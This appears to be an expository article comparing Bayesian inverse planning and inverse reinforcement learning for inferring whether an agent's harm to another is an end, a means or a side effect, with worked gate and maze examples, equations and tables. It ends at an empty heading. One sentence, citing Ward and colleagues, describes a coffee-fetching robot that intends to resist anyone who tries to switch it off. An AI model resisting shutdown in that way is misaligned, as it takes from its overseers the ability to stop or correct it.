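# Inferring helping, hindering and harm from behaviour with Bayesian inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

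## Harm as an end, a means or a side effect

Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning are methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In both, researchers assume that agents mostly choose actions that serve their goals, and infer which goals would have led to the observed actions. Cognitive scientists developed inverse planning to explain how people understand one another. Inverse reinforcement learning comes from machine learning, where engineers wanted a computer to learn a task from someone who already does it well. Either method can be used to interpret behaviour in which one agent helps or harms another, but this is difficult because agents with quite different motives can do the same harmful thing.

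In a simple example, A and B are in a field, each with his own food in a different corner. A walks to his food and shuts a gate on the way. B can only reach his food through that gate, so he goes hungry.

A may want B to go hungry for its own sake. This is harm as an end, or terminal harm, and A would give something up for it even if nothing else followed. A may instead expect that a hungry B will give up and move away, leaving A the whole field. The harm is then a means, or instrumental, because B's loss brings about something else that A wants. Or A may have pushed the open gate shut just to get by, because it had swung across his path. B's loss is then a side effect, because it follows from what A did but contributes nothing to what A wants. It is still a side effect if A foresaw that B would go hungry and shut the gate anyway.

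The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire calls a desire intrinsic when someone wants a thing at least partly for itself, and instrumental when they want it as a means to something else. One desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

The distinction between means and side effects has mattered most to moral philosophers. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber aims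 at a military target and foresees the same number of civilian deaths as a side effect, so an observer could not tell the two apart from the death toll alone.

### What A would do if things were different

A single push of the gate is consistent with all three motives. The motives predict different actions once circumstances change, provided that shutting a gate takes A a little effort, so that he does not do it for no reason.

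| Change in the scene | Harm as an end | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's food has spoiled, so he goes hungry whatever A does | A leaves the gate open | A leaves the gate open | A shuts the gate |
| The open gate no longer blocks A's path | A shuts the gate | A shuts the gate | A leaves the gate open |
| B is moving away that evening, fed or hungry | A shuts the gate | A leaves the gate open | A shuts the gate |

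The top row applies a test from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good were the outcome guaranteed to happen anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car along with it. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money without it, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, though he foresaw both outcomes.

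Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) had earlier used a related test in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. They removed an outcome entirely and checked whether the agent would still act. They applied this to the trolley problem, in which someone can throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. The agent would still throw the switch if the side track were empty, so the one person's death is a side effect. Saving the five is his aim, because he would have no reason to throw the switch if they were not there. The corresponding question for the gate is whether A would bother with it if B were not there.

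Both tests identify side effects, but neither distinguishes means from ends. Ward and colleagues consider this an advantage. On their account, a robot that fetches coffee intends to bring the coffee, but also to acquire the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

Only the bottom row of the table separates harm as an end from harm as a means. In that row, B's departure is guaranteed instead of B's hunger, so an A who still shuts the gate cannot be doing it to get rid of B. He may have some other purpose, such as impressing a third party, and the onlooker would need another guarantee to rule that out. The onlooker therefore infers harm as an end by eliminating other purposes, and the inference is only as good as the onlooker's list of them. A's effort to do the harm doesn't settle the question either, because he may walk a long way round to shut the gate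 if he wants the field enough. His effort is evidence of harm as an end only where nothing else he wants would follow from B's loss.

Mixed motives make the cases in the table harder to tell apart. Suppose A mildly dislikes B and would also quite like the field, but neither motive alone is worth the effort of shutting the gate. If A learns that B is leaving anyway, he leaves the gate open, just as he would if he bore B no ill will. A lighter gate would reveal the ill will. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would not give for any one of these alone. They propose testing several outcomes together and leaving out any that don't affect the decision, such as the charity newsletter that Alice also receives.

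Punishment raises a different difficulty. If A thinks that B deserves to go hungry, A sees B's hunger as justice itself, not as a cause of justice in the way that it might cause B's departure. Philosophers use the term "realizer desire" for wanting something as an instance of what one wants for itself. In every row of the table, this A behaves like someone who wants the harm as an end, but he would leave the gate open for a B who had done nothing wrong.

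Whether harm counts as a means or a side effect also depends on how finely one divides events. In one variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will kill them unless it first hits a man on the loop, which would stop it. The model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues classes hitting him as intended and killing him as unintended, since the collision would stop the trolley whether or not he died. Many people will find this distinction contrived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not clearly resolved it. The gate scene mostly avoids the problem because, on the means reading, B's hunger itself drives him away.

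Finally, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A witness who says that A meant to harm B may therefore be partly expressing an opinion of A's conduct.

### Beliefs, goals and rewards

All of this assumes that A knows where the gate leads. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophical literature in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. An A who hates B but doesn't know that B's food lies beyond the gate is in a similar position.

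An observer therefore has to infer beliefs along with desires, a capacity psychologists call theory of mind. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, traces the term to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have this capacity. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give an example of how much people infer from a few movements. A student leaves his office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it, rounds the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

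To turn such reasoning into a calculation one needs a model of how an agent chooses. The usual one is the Markov decision problem. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, which is a number for how much the agent likes what happens. The rule looks only at the present state and action and ignores how the agent got there. In the field, a state would record where A and B are standing and whether the gate is open. A goal is the state of affairs that the agent is trying to bring about, and the reward expresses it as a number. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, a 2009 model of how people recognise helping and hindering, write the reward of an agent with a simple goal as

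R(s, a) = r(s) − c(s, a)

where r(s) is what the state s is worth to the agent and c(s, a) is the action cost, the effort of taking action a in that state. In their maze a step costs 1 and standing still costs 0.1. They also include a discount factor of 0.99, so that a reward one step later counts for slightly less than the same reward now.

From these ingredients one can compute the value of each action, Q(s, a): the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible from then on. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. Real agents slip, and most models therefore use softmax choice, on which better actions are exponentially more likely:

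P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better action. Ullman and colleagues set it to 2. With two actions that differ in value by 1, the agent then takes the better one about 88 per cent of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, the figure falls to 55 per cent. An observer therefore learns much more about the agent's goals from a long detour than from a choice between nearly equal options.

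The observer's problem runs the other way, from actions to goals, and for this both methods can use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability that the observer gives each goal before seeing anything. The term before it is the probability of the observed actions given the goal, which is calculated from softmax choice. If the three motives in the field make shutting the gate equally likely, this term is the same for all of them, so the observer's beliefs don't change. The observer also cannot use the rule to infer a goal outside the goal space, the set of goals that he considers possible.

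### From moving triangles to two research traditions

Experiments on such judgments draw heavily on a film of about two and a half minutes that Heider and Simmel (1944) made from cardboard cut-outs for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people.

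Another 36 women, told to see the shapes as people, answered questions about them, including why the two triangles fought. Eleven put the fight down to the character of the large triangle, a bully who attacks "without any further reason". Eighteen saw two men fighting over a woman, the disc. This is close to the difference between harm as an end and harm as a means, although all the women watched the same film. The counts should be treated with some caution, because the questionnaire told the women that there was a fight and asked what kind of person the large triangle was before asking for the cause. Thirty-five of the 36 described it as aggressive, mean or something similar, and even those who thought the other two had provoked it mostly called it a bully.

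In something like a gate scene, the film's small triangle and disc shut the large triangle in the house. Heider and Simmel describe this as a trick that frustrates the large triangle's attempt to chase them, which makes shutting the door a means of escape. They concluded that a viewer cannot infer a motive from a movement alone. A disc that enters a house may be hiding or pursuing someone, and the viewer decides which from what happens before and after and what the other figures do. The interpretation depends just as much on what the viewer takes the figures to be. If two animals run in file through high grass, the viewer will see a dog behind a rabbit as chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one as following it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the movement is the same but the prior differs. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a follow-up 75 years later with 32 new videos and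 66 participants, reports that the 1944 study had been cited over 3,000 times.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a general method for predicting behaviour. An observer treats the thing in question as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Some desires are basic, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and citing one of these usually ends a series of "Why?" questions. The observer attributes other desires as means to the basic ones, and needs a special explanation to attribute bizarre or detrimental desires.

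Another person's hunger is not on Dennett's list, so an observer who follows his recipe will keep asking why A wants B to go hungry, and will tend to settle on the field as the explanation. The method therefore favours the means reading before any evidence comes in. That preference may well be sensible, but the eleven women who gave no explanation beyond "bully" evidently did not share it.

In cognitive science, these ideas led to inverse planning. Baker compares it with vision, which people often describe as inverse graphics. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, and the visual system infers the scene from the image. Many scenes could have produced the same image, just as many combinations of belief and desire could have produced the same action, so neither problem has a unique answer without strong prior knowledge. Researchers in this tradition judge a model mainly by whether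 it agrees with what people say about the same behaviour.

The machine-learning research has a different aim. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A few years later, Abbeel and Ng gave a practical reason for doing this in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a task such as driving, it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off everything that matters, and easier to let an expert demonstrate. For that purpose, a reward function is good enough if it leads the machine to drive well, even if it doesn't match the expert's actual motives.

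### The word "hindering"

Ullman and colleagues added explicit social goals to inverse planning. A hindering goal is a second-order goal, meaning that its content depends on another agent's goal. If A has a hindering goal towards B, A acts to keep B from whatever B wants. (Philosophers use "second-order desire" to mean a desire about one's own desires.) If B gives up on the food behind the gate and heads for some berries, a hindering A will try to cut him off from the berries, but an A who only wanted a clear path will not. A model that includes a hindering goal can use this difference to tell hindering from a side effect.

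The model cannot yet distinguish harm as an end from harm as a means. In the experiment, the observed agent had four possible goals: to reach a flower, to reach a tree, to help or to hinder. The model included no further motive for hindering. It used a negative social weight to add the other agent's loss directly to the hinderer's reward, so the hinderer appears to want the harm as an end. Yet an A who hopes to starve B out of the field would block the berries just as a spiteful A would. An observer considering only those four goals would answer "hinder" in both cases, correctly identifying the goal in the scene. To infer anything about the motive, the observer would have to add B's departure to the possible goals, then see what A does when B is leaving anyway.

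## How the two methods infer goals from behaviour

If agent A wants to keep agent B from getting food, A has to know which food B wants and predict how B will try to get it. Representing a hindering goal therefore requires a model of B within A's planning, and Ullman and colleagues extended inverse planning to include one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has no such inner model, although the two methods infer goals by much the same rule.

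### Rewards for objects and rewards for other agents

Ullman and colleagues distinguish two types of agent. A simple agent wants to reach an object and ignores what other agents want. A complex agent predicts what the simple agent will do, and may want either to reach an object itself or to help or hinder the simple agent. In their maze, the complex agent is the larger of two circles and can push the smaller one around. Here, A is the large circle and B is the small one.

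Objects differ in how much an agent wants them and in how close it has to get. A drinking fountain is only any good to someone standing next to it, while a flower is best from close up but still pleasant from across the room. The reward for an object therefore has a scale ρ and a reach δ:

r(s) = max(ρ(1 − d/δ), 0)

Here d is the length of the shortest path through the maze from the agent to the object. With a scale of 1 and a reach of 2.5, the reward is 1 at the flower, 0.6 one step away, 0.2 two steps away and 0 any farther away. With a reach of 0.5, only the flower's own square has a reward, and with a reach of 10.5, the reward extends across the maze. Ullman and colleagues allowed all three reaches and scales from 0.5 to 2.5. The reach can affect whether A's behaviour is interpreted as harmful. If A stops two steps short of the flower, in B's way, A may be hindering B or may simply be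 close enough to enjoy the flower.

A complex agent with a social goal has a different reward:

R_A = w · E[R_B] − c_A

R_B is B's own reward, and E[R_B] is its average over the actions that A expects B to take. The social weight w is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and c_A is the cost of A's action. In the model, the absolute value of w ranges from 1 to 9, where 1 describes an agent who cares little about B compared with its own effort.

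B's reward already has B's effort subtracted from it, so, oddly, a hinderer gets more reward when B walks about without reaching the flower than when B gives up and stands still. As before, moving takes 1 off an agent's reward and standing still takes off 0.1. Suppose w is −3, the flower is worth 1 to B with a reach of 0.5, and A is standing still. A then gets −2.8 for every moment B spends on the flower, 0.2 for every moment B stands idle elsewhere, and 2.9 for every moment B spends walking.

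Ullman (2015), in *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories*, states the idea more generally. A helps B if A's utility rises as B's rises, and hinders B if A's utility falls as B's rises. He imagines a Martian who can plan well but doesn't know how to behave in human society. One could give the Martian an endless list of instructions, such as to bring water to a friend who wants water and soda to a friend who wants soda, but telling it to adopt the friend's goal as its own is far easier. The Martian can then help in situations that nobody listed, sometimes by moving closer to the friend and sometimes by getting out of the way.

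This formula doesn't account for the fact that people often help others towards goals they are unlikely to reach. A's reward depends on what B actually gets, so A will make an effort only if B has some chance of success. Ullman and colleagues suggest letting A's reward depend on B's prospects as well.

### What each agent knows about the other

A predicts B's behaviour with the same softmax planning that the observer applies to A. B uses a much cruder model of A, in which A moves at random with probabilities that depend only on the cost of each move. In general, Ullman and colleagues let one agent represent the other's reasoning about it, but they don't model any deeper levels of reasoning. B therefore never feints towards the tree to lure A away from the flower.

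They also assume that A knows what B wants. This rules out cases like Ullman's example of a triangle that thinks it is helping a circle up a hill, when the circle doesn't want to climb it. An observer who uses the model has to explain the triangle's pushing in some other way, and may well conclude that the triangle is a hinderer. A later version, made for experiments with infants, lets agents differ in what they know.

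Ullman gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. A stranger on Odysseus's ship, as it nears the Sirens, sees the sailors tie their king to the mast and tighten the ropes when he begs to be released. She concludes that they are sadists. The sailors are plainly frustrating what he wants at that moment, but whether they are hindering him depends on whether the formula's reward for B (here, Odysseus) represents what he is trying to do now or what is good for him over the whole voyage.

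### Inferring two goals at once

The observer usually doesn't know B's goal either. Pushing B towards the flower helps him if he wants the flower and hinders him if he wants the tree, so the observer has to consider the two agents' goals together:

P(G_A | actions) ∝ Σ P(actions | G_A, G_B, θ) P(G_A, G_B) P(θ)

G_A and G_B are the agents' goals, and θ stands for the scales, reaches and social weights, which the observer doesn't know. The sum runs over B's possible goals and the values of θ. B can want only the flower or the tree, and A has four possible goals, so there are eight combinations of goals.

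Suppose A is either helping or hindering, each with probability one half, and B is equally likely to want the flower or the tree. B's first steps have a probability of 0.8 if he wants the flower and 0.2 if he wants the tree. A then pushes B towards the flower, which has a probability of 0.9 if this serves A's purpose and 0.1 if it doesn't. The score for helping is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the score for hindering is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the observer should be 74 per cent sure that A is helping. If B's first steps had pointed to the tree instead, the same push should make the observer 74 per cent sure that A was hindering.

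An observer who is already sure of A's motive can use it to learn about other things. In one of Ullman's examples, a mother slaps a child's hand away from a stove, and the child, who trusts her, learns that the stove is dangerous. In another, an older brother slaps the child's hand away from a new toy, and the child learns something about the brother.

In the maze model, all four of A's goals have the same prior, so the observer initially gives a one-in-four chance that A wants to hinder B. That is a fair assumption in an experiment on helping and hindering, but a distrustful one to make about strangers in general. Suppose A does something 20 times as likely under the hindering goal as under any of the others. The observer would then be 87 per cent sure that A is hindering B if the prior was one in four, but only 17 per cent sure if it was one in a hundred.

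The list of goals also leaves out hindering B in order to get an object. A wants either an object or something for B, never both. Ullman left out mixtures, such as wanting to get coffee while also moving a child towards her toy, to keep social and non-social goals distinct, and he considers them easy to add. But adding them would not cover this case, because an A who wants the flower and also wants B to fail is still not hindering B in order to get the flower.

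When A harms B as a means to something else, the observer's answer depends on the rules of the maze. If B is in the way and A shoves him aside to get to the flower, the plan to reach the flower already includes the shove, so the observer will answer "flower". If the benefit lies outside the maze, as it did for the A who hoped to starve B out of the field, the observer will still answer "hinder".

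### Inverse reinforcement learning

In standard IRL the observer knows everything about the Markov decision problem except the reward. The first step in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* was to describe every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, give the condition for a finite world in which the reward depends only on the state:

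(T_obs − T_a)(I − γT_obs)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. T_obs and T_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the observed actions and under the alternative. The product (I − γT_obs)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the agent continues to act as observed. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

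A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, since every comparison is then a tie. Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the rewards that meet it, the one that maximises the total margin by which the observed action beats the next best, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The penalty favours explanations in which only a few states carry a reward.

A separate number for each state is practical only in small worlds. The usual alternative is to describe states by features and learn a weight for each:

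R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

For a person crossing a road, the features φ might be whether a car is coming, how fast it is going and what colour the light is. The weights θ represent how much each feature matters to the person.

Ruiz-Serra and Harré point out that the observer chooses the features and may choose ones that the agent can't perceive. In their example, an observer uses what can be seen on a street to explain the route of a blind man, who finds his way by touch and sound. In a case of harm, it is more serious to leave out features that matter to the agent. If none of the features concerns B's welfare, no choice of weights can represent ill will towards B, however much behaviour the observer sees.

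Abbeel and Ng fitted such models by looking for behaviour whose average feature totals match the expert's. Many different patterns of behaviour have the same totals, though, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principled way to choose among them. They take the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the observed totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. In a world where actions always succeed, this gives

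P(path | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(path))

where Φ(path) is the total of each feature along the path. Two paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and a path that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, the learner compares the observed totals with the totals that the current weights predict. If A spends nine minutes in ten at a certain door and the model predicts six, the weight on that door goes up. Softmax choice works one action at a time, whereas this method compares complete paths.

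*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a large-scale use of the approach in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice suits the approach well because drivers' preferences about hills, traffic and scenery rarely involve hindering other drivers.

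Economists had been using the same choice rule in models of how people decide over time. In those models, people always choose the option that is best for them, but which option is best depends partly on temporary circumstances that the researcher can't see. In maximum-entropy models, the choice itself is partly random. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with the right settings, the two kinds of model give exactly the same probabilities for every sequence of actions. So if A shuts the gate one day for no apparent reason, a softmax model cannot show whether he did so at random or for a reason that only he knew that day.

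### Rewards with probabilities

Ng and Russell's method returns a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour seldom contains enough information to identify just one, and that the observer should assign a probability to every possible reward function. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state, from which it may move by chance to either of two others. The agent may value the first state as an end, or go there as a means of reaching one of the other two. The distinction between ends and means therefore arises even in a problem with only one agent and no harm.

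Their rule can be written as

P(R | actions) ∝ P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(R)

The last factor is the prior on R. Each of the others is the probability that an agent with reward R, choosing by softmax, would take the observed action. Multiplying the factors assumes that the way the agent chooses in a given state stays the same whatever happened earlier. If A shuts the gate today because B shut it on him yesterday, this assumption fails, unless the state includes a record of who shut the gate yesterday.

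Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. An observer with no idea what to expect can treat all rewards within some limit as equally likely. A prior concentrated near zero is better when most states probably don't matter. When the agent is heading for a goal, most states should have low rewards and a few should have high ones. For an adventure game in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure, they used a prior under which similar states tend to have related rewards.

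They also proved that Ng and Russell's method gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward under one of these priors, the Laplacian, which is concentrated near zero. This holds if the observer knows the whole of an optimal policy. The method's technical device for choosing among rewards is therefore equivalent to an assumption about what agents are likely to want.

The reward estimate that is best for choosing actions can be a poor description of the agent. Ramachandran and Amir show that a machine acting in the agent's place does best on average by planning for the mean of the possible rewards. Suppose an observer thinks A's social weight is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The mean is zero, so the machine should ignore B. That may be prudent, but zero is certainly wrong as a description of A, because the observer has already ruled out that A is indifferent to B.

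### One rule, different hypotheses

Replacing "R" with "goal" in Ramachandran and Amir's rule gives the rule for inverse planning. Ruiz-Serra and Harré therefore class the early inverse-planning models as a special case of IRL, in which the agent receives a reward of −1 in every state until it reaches its goal. The two methods differ in which rewards the observer considers, how likely the observer thinks each one is before seeing the behaviour, and whether the observed agent has a model of other agents.

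A reward table has many more values to infer than a small set of social goals. On a 7-by-7 grid, a reward that depends only on A's position is a table of 49 numbers. If it depends on the positions of both A and B, which can't share a square, the table has 49 × 48 = 2,352 numbers. An inverse planner with social goals chooses among four goals and a few values for their strength and reach. It can recognise hindering after a handful of moves, but it can't represent an A who likes a particular corner. The 49-number table can represent any preference for particular squares, but not a goal that depends on what B wants.

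Standard IRL treats the other agent as part of the environment. According to a survey by Arora and Doshi (2021), most approaches use a Markov decision process to describe how a single observed agent interacts with its surroundings. The model then treats B's movements as changes in the environment that follow A's actions with certain probabilities. A may learn that B tends to turn up at the left-hand door, but the model doesn't represent why. Researchers have since built IRL systems for several agents at once.

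Jara-Ettinger's 2019 review, *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, uses the term IRL more broadly, to include inferring helping and hindering. In its opening example, someone waiting for a friend in a coffee shop wonders whether she lost track of time or got the date wrong, then remembers that the shop has a second branch next to her office and realises that she is probably waiting for him there. To work this out, he needs a model of what she knows, what she wants and how she would act on it. These correspond to a reinforcement-learning agent's model of the world, reward function and planner. Running the model forwards predicts what she will do, and running it backwards from what she did gives her beliefs and desires. Jara-Ettinger reports that Bayesian versions come close to human judgments of goals, beliefs, desires and helpfulness in simple animated displays.

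The parallel is persuasive but limited, as Jara-Ettinger acknowledges. Researchers disagree about what a reward function corresponds to in the mind, and have treated it as a goal, a desire or an intention. Many models also need a complete description of what an agent believes, but a human observer doesn't. When Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out wine, an onlooker infers that she didn't know about the wine, without needing to consider whether she knows the speed of sound.

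A reward function doesn't show where the rewards come from, which is a more serious limit for anyone trying to interpret harm. Someone who goes out for coffee may want the coffee, the company, or both, and Jara-Ettinger argues that actions alone can't show how many such motives the person has. The observer needs to know beforehand what people tend to want in such situations, and without that knowledge also can't predict what the person will want in a new one. Desires can also depend on one another. A person may like coffee with sugar but neither alone, and similarly A may want B to go hungry only if B has cheated him. A single number for B's hunger can't express that condition.

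People with the same beliefs and desires also think differently. They forget things, get impatient and overlook solutions that seem obvious later. If A forgets that B's food is beyond the gate and shuts the gate, a model that assumes everyone plans alike may well mistake this for malice. Jara-Ettinger therefore concludes that a theory of mind needs a more human model of thinking than reinforcement learning provides.

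Searching through candidate rewards is also slow, because it takes a lot of computing to make a separate plan for each one. Neural networks are faster once trained, but the best one available in 2019 needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. Jara-Ettinger estimated that a baby learning that way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day.

### When B's food moves to another door

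Suppose a room has a left door, a right door, a flower and a tree. Each morning A starts in the middle and either stays there or takes one step to a door, the flower or the tree. Staying subtracts nothing from A's reward, and stepping subtracts 1. B's food is behind the left door. B gets the food, for a reward of 1, unless A is standing in that doorway. To keep the sums short, the example ignores B's effort. On the first morning, A steps into the left doorway.

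One observer is an inverse planner that considers four possible goals for A in the maze: flower, tree, help and hinder. It assumes that the flower or the tree is worth 3 to an A who wants it, and that the social weight is 3 for a helper and −3 for a hinderer. Another observer uses IRL with A's position as the only feature, and learns that standing at the left door is worth 3 to A. Many other values for the door would fit, but 3 makes the comparison simple.

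| A's choice on the first morning | Value to a hindering A | Value to an A who likes the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the left door | −1 | 2 |
| Stay in the middle | −3 | 0 |
| Go anywhere else | −4 | −1 |

The columns differ by 3 in every row. Softmax choice depends only on the differences in value between an agent's options, so the two explanations fit equally well. With β = 2, both give a probability of about 97 per cent that A goes to the left door. Seeing A make the same choice every morning for a year would not favour either explanation.

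Then someone moves B's food behind the right door. The IRL model still gives a probability of 97 per cent that A will go to the left door, because the reward is there, and only about 1 in 400 that he will go to the right. The inverse planner now gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that A is hindering, and predicts with about the same confidence that he will go to the right door.

More data of this kind won't fix the IRL model. With data on A at both doors, the model can assign a reward to each, but it will then predict A at each door about half the time, wherever B's food is.

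However, the inverse planner's inference after the first morning was right by luck. Hindering came out as almost certain only because no other goal on the list would take A to the left door. If "likes the left door" is added with the same prior as the others, that goal and the hindering goal each end the first morning at just under 50 per cent, and the prediction for the next day is evenly split. The two goals can't be told apart until B's food moves. A then follows the food, which is good evidence of hindering and raises its probability above 99 per cent.

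The IRL model needs two additions to catch up. One is a record of where B's food is, as part of the state. The other is a social feature in the reward:

R = θ · [A is at the left door] + w · E[R_B] − c_A

The bracket equals 1 if A is at the left door and 0 otherwise. Setting θ = 3 and w = 0 gives the A who likes the left door, and setting θ = 0 and w = −3 gives the hinderer. Mixtures such as θ = 1.5 and w = −1.5 fit the first morning just as well. On the second morning, an A with this mixture would find the two doors equally attractive, so his going to the right door is evidence for ill will and against a liking for the left door.

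To compute E[R_B], the model also has to predict what B will do, and if B's food is out of sight, the observer has to infer its location from B's movements. An IRL model that includes all of this has the same nested model of B as the inverse planner. Given the same possible rewards and the same prior, the two methods will always produce the same inferences. Their results for the doors differed because of what the modellers had put into the state and the reward.

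A simpler fix would be to add a feature for standing in whichever doorway B is heading for. This would give the right answer in this room, but if B started climbing in through a window, someone would have to add a feature for windows. A feature defined by B's own reward already covers the window, for the same reason that the Martian doesn't need an endless list.

| | Inverse planning with social goals | Standard IRL |
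|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | A's goal, while allowing for each goal B might have | A's reward function |
| Goal space | Flower, tree, help or hinder, with a few strengths and reaches | Any reward for each state, or any weights on the chosen features |
| Prior | Equal for all four goals | Varies; often favours rewards near zero |
| How A chooses | Softmax choice | Optimally (Ng and Russell), by softmax choice (Ramachandran and Amir) or by a softmax over whole paths (Ziebart and colleagues) |
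| Model of B | A planner with his own goal, which A knows | Part of the environment |
| B's food moves | A hindering A follows it | A stays at the old door, unless the state includes B's goal and the reward includes B's |
| Harm as a means | No separate hypothesis | Possible only if the state includes what B's loss brings about |

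## What mathematics says about telling ends from means

The inverse planner in the maze had no separate hypothesis for harm as a means to another goal. With that hypothesis added, the gate scene becomes a small probability problem. An observer can answer some questions about A's motive by watching him, but can answer others only from the prior.

### The gate scene in numbers

Suppose A's food is worth 5 to him and he can reach it by two routes. Effort reduces his reward by 1 on one route and by 3 on the other. One of the routes runs through the gate, which A has to push shut to get by, and B then loses 2. A chooses by softmax with β = 1. To keep the sums short, we assume he values later rewards as much as present ones.

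If B's loss is a side effect, A weighs only food against effort. If it is a means, A also gains 4 later, when B gives up and leaves him the whole field. If it is an end, A has a social weight of −2, so B's loss of 2 is itself worth 4 to him. The table gives the value to A of the gate route, the value to him of the other route, and the probability that he shuts the gate.

| A's motive | Gate on the short route | Gate on the long route |
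|---|---|---|
| Side effect | 4 against 2: 0.88 | 2 against 4: 0.12 |
| Means | 8 against 2: 0.998 | 6 against 4: 0.88 |
| End | 8 against 2: 0.998 | 6 against 4: 0.88 |

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.90 for a side effect, 0.08 for a means and 0.02 for an end. If the gate is on the short route, A will probably shut it whatever his motive, so seeing him do so only lowers the probability of a side effect from 0.90 to 0.89.

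If the gate is on the long route, A has to go out of his way to shut it. Multiplying each prior by the probability of what A did under that hypothesis gives 0.90 × 0.119 = 0.107 for a side effect, 0.08 × 0.881 = 0.070 for a means and 0.02 × 0.881 = 0.018 for an end. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09. About sixteen shuttings on the short route would change the observer's beliefs as much.

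| Costly shuttings seen | Side effect | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The side-effect explanation soon becomes very unlikely. The means explanation stays four times as likely as the end explanation, as it was at the start, however many shuttings there are, because both give every shutting the same probability.

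A more distrustful observer might start with 0.50 for a side effect and 0.25 for each of the other two. After one costly shutting, this observer's probabilities become 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44, and with endless repetition they approach 0, 0.50 and 0.50. The two observers could watch A all his life and still disagree about whether he is spiteful, whereas in many statistical problems people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. These two can settle their disagreement only with another kind of evidence, such as how often people in experiments pay to harm someone for no further gain.

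### When the list of motives is incomplete

Suppose instead that the observer never considers the field as a motive, only whether the harm is a side effect or an end, with the priors of these two in the same ratio as before. The probability that harm is the end rises to 0.14 after one costly shutting, 0.90 after three and more than 0.99 after five, and it approaches 1 as the shuttings continue.

The model's fit would not reveal the observer's mistake. In the long run, the observer's model gives each shutting a probability of 0.88, exactly as the fuller model does. An observer who doesn't consider spite as a possible motive makes the opposite mistake with the same confidence, and concludes that A must want the field.

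### Taking the later gain away

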